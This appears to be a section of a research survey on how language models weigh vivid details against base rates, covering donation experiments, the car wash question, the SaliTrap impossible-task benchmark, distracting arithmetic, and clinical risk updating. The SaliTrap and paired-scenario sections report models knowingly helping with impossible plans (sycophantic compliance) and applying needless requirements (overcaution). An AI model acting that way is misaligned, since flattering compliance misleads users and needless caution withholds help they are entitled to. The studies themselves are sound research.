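There are two reasons to doubt that sympathy was building up. First, the required format put the donation first and the explanation last, so a model that followed it strictly would have chosen the amount before writing any visible reasons. Some of the models reason privately first, however, and others may have written their steps before the form. Second, if sympathy were building up, the instruction to think about the victims' suffering should have had the largest effect. That instruction raised gifts in both conditions, but it increased d less than the general instruction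 did.

The texts suggest that models may favour the child for a simpler reason than sympathy. The general instruction asked them to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help, and the most effective use of the money. Only the letter about the child says that the gift will change a life, so a model that looks for evidence of impact will find it there and not in the figures. Reading the models' reasoning could settle this by showing whether they mention Rokia's suffering or the promised result.

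The cost-effectiveness instruction removed the gap by raising gifts after the figures by 40 cents and gifts to the named child by 15 cents. People who think analytically instead give less to the child and no more to the group. Raiyan recommends a similar instruction for systems that evaluate grants or aid requests, asking them to reason about impact per dollar and the number of beneficiaries. That may be a good policy for a charity, but the instruction tells the model what to value, so its effect doesn't show that the model had been making a mistake.

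### Explaining the bias

In the experiment with Rokia, Small and colleagues also had half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The lesson reduced donations to Rokia, so these participants gave similar amounts in both cases: $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures.

Raiyan gave models the same lesson. Gifts to named children did not change, but gifts after the figures fell by 18 cents, which widened the gap from 36 cents to 54. He calls this a direct analogue of the human result. It is closer to the opposite, because the lesson reduced people's gifts to the child and models' gifts to the group. (A summary table in the paper has the lesson shrinking the effect, which contradicts his own account of the experiment.)

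About 94% of answers to a follow-up question showed knowledge of the effect. Raiyan concludes that models have this knowledge but can't apply it to their own choices.

His instructions offer another explanation. In every experiment after the first, he told the model that it was a participant in a study and should answer "as a person would". In the lesson, it then read that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, so a model that gives less after reading the figures is following its instructions. Toubia and colleagues' imitations of survey participants have the same problem, because a model playing a person may reveal its beliefs about people rather than its own tendencies.

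A third experiment is harder to explain this way. In one version of the lesson, the model read that the preference for identifiable victims is irrational and that it should be consistent and put money where it would do the most good. The effect was 0.27, only slightly below the 0.30 and 0.35 after two purely descriptive lessons. Even here, the model had conflicting instructions, and it saw only one appeal at a time, so it had no other donation to compare with its own for consistency.

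In another experiment, the prompt included both Rokia and the figures, and the model could divide the $5. On average, models gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for the food crisis, and kept the rest. This is the clearest sign of a preference, because models could give to either cause and gave Rokia nearly twice as much. When Small and colleagues showed people Rokia's letter with the figures, gifts to her fell from $2.38 to $1.43, but those people could not give to a general fund instead.

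### A gift is not a probability

We can't calculate a base-rate weight from these experiments, or from the one on course choice, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much of $5 someone should give to Rokia. That depends on the giver's values as well as on the facts about how much good the money would do. Small and colleagues say that a life has no correct value, so nobody can show that people give too much to the child or too little to the group. The bias is only that people treat similar needs inconsistently.

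Even calling a model inconsistent for favoring Rokia assumes that the two gifts do equal good. Suppose a model assigns a dollar an 80% chance of helping Rokia, but only a 50% chance of helping anyone if it goes to a crisis affecting millions. If the model weighs everyone's welfare equally, it should favor Rokia. Those estimates might be wrong, and a vivid letter might have caused them, but the error would then be in the probabilities, where Bayes' rule does apply. An experimenter could separate errors in probability from differences in how much a model values each recipient by asking how likely each gift is to help, as well as how much the model would give.

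The same difficulty affects Raiyan's experiment on the number of victims. Gifts averaged $3.29 for one hungry child and $2.38 for three million. People show a similar pattern, called compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help. Giving the same amount each time would be reasonable, because $5 buys about the same amount of food however many people are hungry, although Raiyan suggests that a rational giver would donate more as the number of victims rises. Giving less to the larger group is harder to defend, unless the giver doubts that money reaches the victims of a large crisis. The single child also had a name and an age, so the number of victims wasn't the only difference between the two cases.

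### What the descriptions added

The best evidence about vivid detail comes from an experiment that Raiyan modelled on Kogut and Ritov's. All the texts described children at a medical centre who might die of malnutrition and a treatable illness unless someone paid for their care. The plainest version gave no further details, while the fullest described each child. Rokia, for example, had large brown eyes and two small braids, and used to help her mother carry water from the well.

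The full description raised the average gift from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child, and from $3.13 to $3.59 for a group of eight, although the need was almost the same in both versions and braids are not a reason to give money. The increase for one child is about 5% of the $5 scale. This is similar to the benchmark for vivid wording that leaves the facts unchanged, a shift in people's attitudes of a third of a point on a nine-point scale.

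This comparison comes much closer to isolating vividness than the one between Rokia and the figures, but the full version also gave Rokia's weight, 28 pounds, which indicates how ill she was. The prompt again asked for a person's answer.

It also suggests that models and people respond to different things. Kogut and Ritov's students gave more only when the identified victim was alone, which Kogut and Ritov attributed to the distress that a single child arouses. The models responded to descriptions of eight children at least as strongly as to a description of one. Raiyan still concludes that distress drives the models' gifts, because models that rated their distress higher tended to give more. But the donation question came before the ratings on the form, so a model may have produced ratings to match the gift it had already written down. Emotion-like representations inside models, which researchers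 have looked for, would be better evidence than these ratings.

The child's name contributed little to the effect. When Raiyan added details about one child in steps, stating an age raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding the child's sex, name and home town lowered it to $3.27. The full description raised it to $3.62.

The last experiment shows how strongly the result depends on the texts. It compared named children in the United States, Moldova and Mali with statistics about sick children in the same places. The effect (d) was between 0.99 and 1.26, several times larger than in the first experiment. One child, Emily, was a seven-year-old from Appalachia with freckles and a dog called Biscuit. Her text also said that her life was in danger without financial help, while the matching text gave only the statistic that 50,000 children in the region had serious, treatable illnesses and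 families who couldn't afford the care. If a model gave Emily more, the reason may have been the freckles or the dog, or that only her text said a child could die.

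## The car wash question and other conspicuous but irrelevant details

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The correct answer was to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

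The typical explanation for answering "walk" is that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Those would be good reasons to walk to a café, but the distance doesn't matter on this trip because the car has to be at the car wash.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models said "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Wunderlich also had 10,000 people choose between the same two answers, and 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others may have clicked without reading, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because 57% of all participants would have had to click at random if everyone who read the question got it right.

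In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that models have since learned the question from the internet, so the original wording is no longer a good test.

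A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro output the correct answer, "drive", but the reason in its response was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

### How much the purpose counts

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how distance and purpose combine to affect a model's answer. They gave seven open models the car wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and recorded the log odds of "walk" over "drive" as each model's next word. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop.

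A model that accounted for the purpose of the trip would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. In all seven models, though, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee. The goal of washing a car only lowered the log odds of walking by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. For six of the models, this was too small to outweigh the preference for walking at short distances, and they switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

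The two considerations add up, like the terms in the weighted form of Bayes' rule. Adding works for pieces of evidence that each make an answer more or less likely, but it doesn't work for a requirement, because the car has to be at the car wash however short the distance is.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred to drive to the car wash at every distance, but its answers also varied with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away, with log odds of 0.9, or a probability of about 71%. The car wash lowers the log odds by about 2.5, which reduces the probability of walking to about 17%. Someone who asked only the original question would see the model choose to drive and conclude that it had understood.

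In these measurements, each model had to answer at once, so they don't show how it would answer after reasoning. Li and colleagues also wrote 500 prompts with a similar structure, which 14 models answered freely. On scenarios with three versions, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the misleading cue became weaker. Most models did worst on prompts where something has to be present at the destination, as the car does at a car wash.

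### Requests that nobody could carry out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions. Unlike the car wash question, which has a sensible answer, these ask for help with something impossible. One user needs 300 kilograms of sand moved 120 metres by hand using a funnel, but the sand would run out of the bottom. The user gives the funnel's dimensions, the maximum load, the worker's stride and the price per trip, and asks how many trips are necessary and what they will cost.

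The questions contain four kinds of impossible premise:

- **Missing prerequisite:** a tool lacks a property that the task needs, like the funnel.
- **Environmental mismatch:** the surroundings stop a tool from working, as when an expedition wants to use compasses in a very strong magnetic field.
- **Temporal or physiological violation:** the plan would reverse time or require an ability that no human body has. One student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam whose results are already out.
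- **Rule mismatch:** someone offers a substitute that an institution won't accept, such as amusement-park tokens at a supermarket checkout.

A judge model sorted the answers under five labels. A "strict pass" is an answer that identifies the problem early and declines the task. "Sycophantic compliance" means the answer identifies the problem early but does the task anyway. "CoT hijacked" (CoT is short for chain of thought) means the answer focuses on the numbers and identifies the problem only later. A "hard fail" is an answer that never objects, and a "refusal" is one that declines without showing any understanding of why.

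The table shows how often each of the 12 models noticed the problem early, and what it did next.

| Model | Noticed early and declined | Noticed early and complied | Noticed early, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 51% |
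| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 40% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the most traps (54.8%), while eight of the twelve models avoided fewer than 30%. GLM-5.1 detected the problem slightly more often than Opus 4.7 but avoided only half as many traps, because it usually did the task anyway.

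Wu and colleagues make a stronger claim, reporting that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising the trap. Their calculation leaves out answers in which the model recognised the trap and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 62% of the cases where it noticed the trap early, and Opus 4.7 in about 20%.

The rate of late objections is less certain. For eleven of the models, the published rates of strict passes, sycophantic compliance and hard fails add up to about 99% or more, but another published ratio implies that a further 7% to 17% of their answers contain a late objection. The hard-fail rates therefore probably include those answers, even though Wu and colleagues define a hard fail as an answer with no objection.

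Models also avoided fewer traps when the prompt contained more numbers, and this held for all four kinds of premise. The prompts contained about six numbers on average. Wu and colleagues think the numbers lead the model to calculate. This is plausible, but prompts with many numbers may also differ in length or difficulty. Giving models the same prompt with some of the numbers removed would be a better test.

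### Questions chosen because models failed them

These rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong. They tried each question on one of four strong models and kept it only if the model failed. If the model detected the trap too easily, they had another model rewrite the question to hide it better. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses.

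Selecting questions that Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong also complicates comparisons between models, because those four models' scores may be too low relative to the other eight. The four models' developers have since released stronger ones.

Some answers counted as failures may not be mistakes. The expedition asks for the best navigation plan and says that its GPS devices have already failed. A helpful answer might say that compasses won't work there either, and then plan a route using a map and landmarks. The judge could label that answer as sycophantic compliance, because it points out the problem and still gives a plan. An answer that calculates first and then says the task is impossible also counts as a failure, even though it does tell the user.

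### Whether the models knew better

Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took cases of sycophantic compliance from four models and asked again in three ways. They hinted that the task might be impossible, said that the question was a trap, or dropped the task and asked only whether the key statement, such as that a funnel can't hold sand, was true.

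The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of these cases when the task was removed, and about as often when they were told of the trap. The hint worked almost as well for three of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected itself only 60% of the time.

This is weak evidence that knowledge was missing and then reappeared, because the models had already identified the problem in every case. The experiment leaves out the hard fails, where a model might have lacked the knowledge. It does show that a model can identify that a plan won't work and still help with it. Perhaps the model treats the request as hypothetical, or has learned to give people what they ask for.

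Wu and colleagues' test of three short instructions provides better evidence on the hard fails. They placed the instructions before all 1,145 questions and tried them on two models. The table shows the share of traps each model avoided.

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check that the tools, materials and conditions meet the task's basic requirements | 57.4% | 42.5% |
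| Beware of a hidden premise that is impossible in reality | 47.8% | 34.7% |
| State in one sentence whether the task is feasible, then continue or stop | 43.8% | 32.1% |

All three instructions helped and made hard fails much rarer. With the one-sentence verdict, GLM-5.1's hard fails dropped from 27% to 0.2%, so the model almost always raised the problem, but it avoided only 43.8% of the traps. Most of the other answers must have pointed out the problem and then gone ahead, even though the instruction said to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format produced a token verdict, which the model then ignored.

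### Too much caution

Every SaliTrap question asks for something impossible, so a model that called everything impossible would get a perfect score. An experimenter would also need possible versions of the same requests, such as moving the sand in a bucket, to find out whether a warning helps a model tell the two apart or only makes it answer "impossible" more often.

Li and colleagues built such a test for questions like the car wash one. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit changed which of two actions was better. A model must answer both versions correctly to show that it is responding to the requirement.

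Li and colleagues gave the pairs to ten models available in July 2026. All ten were more likely to apply a requirement that wasn't there than to miss one that was. The models applied an absent requirement in 12% to 39% of their answers to the edited versions, compared with 10% for the human raters. The human rate is artificially low because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but applied one needlessly 18% of the time.

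Even so, the models did worst on problems like the car wash question, where something has to be present at the destination. They chose the right action 73% of the time on these problems, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they gave the correct answer, "drive", 46% of the time on average.

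Instructions helped much less on these pairs than on SaliTrap. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models. One instruction was to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model made the model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, by about 4 percentage points. Another instruction, to imagine that the most salient resource was unavailable, made DeepSeek-R1 apply needless requirements 31 points more often and didn't help it notice real ones. The models had less room to improve here than on SaliTrap, since they already noticed most of the requirements. But the warnings in SaliTrap might also have made models apply needless requirements, and Wu and colleagues could not have detected this.

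The benefit of an instruction can also disappear in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short reasoning template led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 trials. When the same template was part of a longer prompt like those that commercial products use, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. With the second version, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but five of them did not recommend driving.

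### An extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Researchers had noticed a similar weakness in arithmetic several years earlier. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 simple school problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each. For example, a problem about how many fairground tickets Jeanne should buy might also mention how far her neighbour travels to the bus station. An early OpenAI model that wrote out its reasoning solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered ones. The score on the altered problems rose to 78% when the model was told it could ignore irrelevant information, and to 88% when the researchers took the most common of 20 answers.

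In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on math word problems containing irrelevant details that seem to matter. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such details added, accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case, and the decline was significant even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

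Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning. But the models may have been reasoning about what the problem's writer meant. Textbook problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a reader might suppose the small kiwis don't count. That is still a mistake, because small kiwis are kiwis, but a person could make it too.

Schoolchildren make worse mistakes. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes a French study from 1980 in which first- and second-graders read that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and were asked the captain's age. 78% of them calculated an answer from the numbers, such as 36. The children may have known that this made no sense, but thought that a maths question required a number.

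Later reasoning models are much better at ordinary school problems. Strohmaier and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 of their standard problems in each of five attempts. They also used 39 classic problems that are hard to answer sensibly without thinking about the situation, like the one about the captain. Another is how many one-metre planks someone can saw from four 2.5-metre planks. The answer is eight, because the leftover half-metre pieces are no use. On the 39 classic problems, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer 51% of the time, o3 79.5% and GPT-5 80%.

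These problems differ from the ones with an added sentence, so they don't show how GPT-5 would do on the kiwi problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, came closer to testing this by generating problems in which they could control the irrelevant information exactly. That information still affected the models they tested, but training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

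### Dull numbers and the vividness hypothesis

A distance of 50 metres is dry information, while washing one's own car is concrete and personal. If models favoured vivid information over dry information, as Nisbett and Ross thought people do, they would have taken the car into account and ignored the distance. SaliTrap is a more extreme case, because a worker trying to carry sand in a funnel is easy to picture, yet the models focused on the price per trip.

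Dull, irrelevant numbers can mislead people too, as the children who added sheep to goats show. More than a quarter of Wunderlich's 10,000 participants also chose to walk to the car wash. The results are clearer evidence against the vividness hypothesis than for a difference between people and models, especially since Wu and colleagues did not test people on SaliTrap.

Bar-Hillel's idea that people judge by whatever seems most relevant fits both people and models better. Distance is usually the most relevant fact in deciding whether to walk or drive, and the numbers are usually the most relevant part of an arithmetic problem.

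Shi and colleagues' results support this explanation. Accuracy was 63% when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 81% when it was about something else, such as a shoe size. Accuracy was also slightly lower when the sentence's number was similar in size to the others (70%) than when it was much larger or smaller (75%). If models gave the most weight to whatever contrasts with its surroundings, as in Bordalo and colleagues' definition of salience, a shoe size of 1,000 in a problem about fairground tickets should have been the more distracting detail. The harmful details seem to be the ones that look useful, so "salience bias", Wu and colleagues' name for what goes wrong in SaliTrap, may be misleading.

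Li and colleagues also tested irrelevant details that don't look useful, such as a clause saying that the couch had a light grey fabric cover. Adding these clauses changed the models' choices by no more than about 2 percentage points. The cover is concrete and easy to picture, so this is some evidence against a vividness effect in models, but not strong evidence, because a grey cover isn't exciting. A clause saying that the couch was the last thing the owner's late grandmother ever bought might have had more influence.

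### Striking price charts

A stock chart can be more visually striking than a number in a sentence usually is. Bini and colleagues gave models a task that Bose and colleagues had used with people in 2022, in which the participant sees a chart of a stock's past price and decides how much of a fixed sum to invest in it. In the human experiment, the visual salience of the price path helped explain how much people invested.

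Bini and colleagues found that salience influenced GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than it influenced smaller models from the same families, which made the larger models more like people in this respect.

Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on training with human feedback, which makes their preferences more human. Or the larger models may simply have been better at reading charts. A model that can barely make out a sudden price jump won't be influenced by it, so it will seem less biased than one that sees it clearly.

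## Patient details against a stated prior risk

Medical questions can have a correct answer because researchers often know how common a disease is and how accurate its test is. A diagnosis also doesn't depend on anyone's values or tastes, as a gift or an investment does. Someone who gives an alarming result too much weight may order treatment that the patient doesn't need.

### A positive mammogram

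In the best-known medical problem about base rates, a 40-year-old woman tests positive on a routine mammogram. About 1% of women like her have breast cancer. The mammogram detects 80% of cancers, but 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. The question is how likely she is to have cancer.

The likelihood ratio is 80/9.6, or about 8.3. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 99 gives a probability of about 7.8%. The test result is fairly strong evidence because it raises her risk nearly eightfold, but she is still much more likely to be healthy than ill.

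David Eddy, an American physician, reported in 1982 that about 95 of 100 doctors had answered around 75% to an almost identical problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that physicians often answer with the test's detection rate, the same confusion as with the grinding gearbox. This differs slightly from ignoring the base rate, because someone who treated cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, and otherwise followed Bayes' rule, would answer 89%.

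The problem is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases like the ones used earlier for gearboxes. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide. In a 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, students solved 16% of such problems when they got percentages and 46% when they got counts.

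*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (Araya, 2025) describes a study in which children in the fourth to sixth grades could not solve base-rate problems when given probabilities, but sixth-graders given counts did as well as adults given probabilities. Even with counts, many people fail. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023) reports that fewer than 40% of people solve problems with nested counts, such as 10 out of 140 cases in a total of 300.

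### Chatbots and the formula

Talboy and Fuller gave the mammography problem to chatbots in March and August 2023. ChatGPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule and got the right answer in March, but got it wrong in August. Google's Bard did the reverse. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, was right. They describe one answer per model on each date, so the changes may be due to chance.

Talboy and Fuller also took the numbers out of the question and still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models answered 10% and Bard answered 80%. They call 10% the rate of the disease and 7.7% the correct answer, but a positive result from a useful test can't lower the risk from 10% to 7.7%. Without the numbers, the right answer also depends on which figures the model assumes, so this version of the question provides only weak evidence of base-rate neglect.

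For *ChatGPT and post-test probability* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT to make up worked examples of Bayes' rule. It made more errors with medical terms than with the terms of pure probability.

By 2024 leading models handled such problems well. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and an early Gemini model for ten biases in medical advice. The models' biases were generally larger than those of practising clinicians in earlier research, but base-rate neglect was an exception. On a question about a positive viral screening test, the models corrected for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other. This agrees with Li and Rui's results on problems that supplied every number.

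A wrong answer to the mammography problem would now be surprising, because current models do far harder calculations. But a model may get it right by remembering the problem, as with the engineers and lawyers, so a correct answer is little evidence that the model weighs base rates properly.

### An earlier estimate of the same patient's risk

Doctors usually reassess a patient as new measurements arrive, and rarely have to calculate a percentage from a prevalence and one test result. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) examines how models handle this reassessment. The study used MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records, to select 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed a mechanical ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who did not. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model read a patient's measurements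 and estimated the patient's chance of going on a ventilator within the next day.

Eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters made these estimates with and without their own previous assessment of the patient. Including the previous assessment increased each model's average error by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

To test how much the earlier risk estimate mattered, Zeng and Zhang replaced it with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and kept the current measurements fixed. They left the rest of the earlier assessment blank. They ran this experiment only on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its chain of thought switched off. They then repeated it with other patients and a different outcome, which was whether the patient would need drugs to raise blood pressure.

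| | Ventilator | Blood-pressure drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the new estimate per ten points of supplied risk | 3.05 points | 2.89 points |
| Average rise when the supplied risk went from 10% to 90% | 26.2 points | 24.5 points |
| Cases in which the new estimate never fell as the supplied risk rose | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| Extra error when the supplied risk was misleading | 26.2 points | 24.5 points |

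If the supplied risk were a base rate, the odds should be 81 times as high when that risk is 90% as when it is 10%. A 26-point rise near the middle of the scale, from 37% to 63%, makes them only 2.9 times as high. That would be a base-rate weight of about 0.24, which is much too low.

But the model read the supplied number as its own earlier estimate for the same patient, so the number wasn't a base rate. Each set of measurements covered the previous 24 hours and so already summarised the evidence behind any earlier estimate. A model that treats the estimate as a prior and then updates on the measurements uses much of the same evidence twice. On this reading, 0.24 is too high, and the shift looks like anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to an earlier number.

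A little weight could still be reasonable, because averaging two noisy readings of the same record can be better than using one. Qwen3-8B's readings were very noisy. Given one patient who went on a ventilator within a day and one who didn't, it rated the first as riskier only about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In almost 30% of cases, its estimate fell at some point as the supplied risk rose, which neither sound reasoning nor simple anchoring explains.

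Zeng and Zhang called a supplied risk misleading if it was 10% for a patient who went on a ventilator within the day or 90% for one who did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.588 with misleading numbers and 0.326 when the numbers pointed the right way. The error with misleading numbers was worse than the 0.5 that a model would get by always answering 50%. The difference of 0.262 is the same 26-point shift, measured as error against the actual outcomes, so it isn't a separate finding.

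Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated reduced that assessment's influence by 1.3 points but slightly increased the average error. A more informative test would present the same number once as an earlier estimate, where it should have very little effect, and once as the share of similar patients who needed a ventilator, where it should have a large effect.

Qwen3-8B also responded strongly to new evidence. When the experimenters held the earlier assessment fixed, much worse breathing measurements raised the model's estimate by 45 points, while much better ones lowered it by 26. Zeng and Zhang regard this asymmetry as a fault, and it could mean that the model overweights signs of deterioration. But the better measurements may have been weaker evidence, because the experimenters kept all measurements within physiological limits. A patient whose blood oxygen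 is 96% can lose seven percentage points but can't gain seven.

### The same symptoms in stronger words

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, came closer to testing vivid wording. They had GPT-4o add mild intensifiers to patients' messages, so that someone whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing wrote that they "really sometimes hurt". In another version, it added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". Ten physicians and five models then decided whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original message.

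The colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. The hedges, which make a message less emphatic, lowered accuracy almost as much, so these drops may not be mainly an effect of vividness. The table averages accuracy over the three decisions.

| | Colourful wording | Hedged wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 83.6% | 86.1% | −2.5 |
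| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 81.6% | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 81.0% | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.2% | 73.3% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.9% | 71.9% | −1.0 |

With only about 220 cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the models' differences are no larger overall than the physicians'. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewriting. Qwen also lost about 11 points when GPT-4o merely removed references to the patient's gender. Much of the loss may therefore come from rewriting of any kind. The study didn't include a neutral paraphrase, which would have shown how much.

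Small changes in wording could still seriously affect the models' advice. One patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing, and asked whether it was a side effect of treatment. When GPT-4o reworded the message to say "some" difficulty and ask whether it was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests. The physicians recommended both for either version.

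The comparison with physicians is less clear than it seems. Their accuracy on the original messages is inflated, because each physician's own vote helped determine the correct answer. And a patient who says something really hurts may be in more pain, so a changed recommendation isn't always a mistake.

To address this second problem, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. Choosing cases this way largely explains the physicians' stability but not the models' losses.

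### Irrelevant remarks and patients' own words

GPT-4o was asked which kind of virus was causing a six-year-old boy's red urine and pain on urinating. The question also included a joke by the boy that the plot of his favourite mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a direct clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, but the correct virus has double-stranded DNA.

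The joke comes from *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), which added an irrelevant sentence to each of a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Some sentences used a medical term figuratively, and others attributed a health problem to a bystander, such as an aunt's friend or a pet. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 points, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. The figurative terms lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points for proprietary models and 10.9 for general-purpose open models. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

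Vividness could explain the errors, since a joke about a novel is more colourful than a urine test. But every added sentence also contained a term from one of the wrong answers, so a model could go wrong just by matching words, as in semantic leakage. Or it may have treated the detail as relevant because it was included, as with the small kiwis. An equally odd joke unrelated to the answers would help to separate these explanations from vividness.

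*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested the effect of rewriting the whole case rather than adding a sentence. A model retold 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one concerned with money and work and the other with family and tradition. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the first patient's and 53.1% on the second's.

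In one case, the clinical version said the patient had no hallucinations. The patient's version said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of eleven models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version. Given the patient's version, eight of the eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The two sentences state the same fact, so the change in diagnosis resembles a vividness effect, although this is one example from a long narrative.

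Vividness is only one of several possible causes of the loss across the whole study. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually added details that could matter to a diagnosis. The loss was still 6.5 points in the 106 questions with the fewest such additions and a clearly stated age.

Step-by-step reasoning, which solves the mammography problem, hardly narrowed the gap between the clinical and patient versions. The gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7 when the model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary alone. However, the model sometimes invented details in the summary.

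A dramatic description can also be stronger evidence from some patients than from others. If a careful patient says "worst pain ever" ten times as often in an emergency as in a minor illness, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 10. For a patient who says it about every ache, the ratio is 1.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested whether seven open models take into account how patients describe their symptoms. Simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but their judgements of how urgent the case was improved little as they learned more. Naming the inferred style in the prompt helped several of them, which suggests that they could recognise exaggeration but failed to adjust for it.

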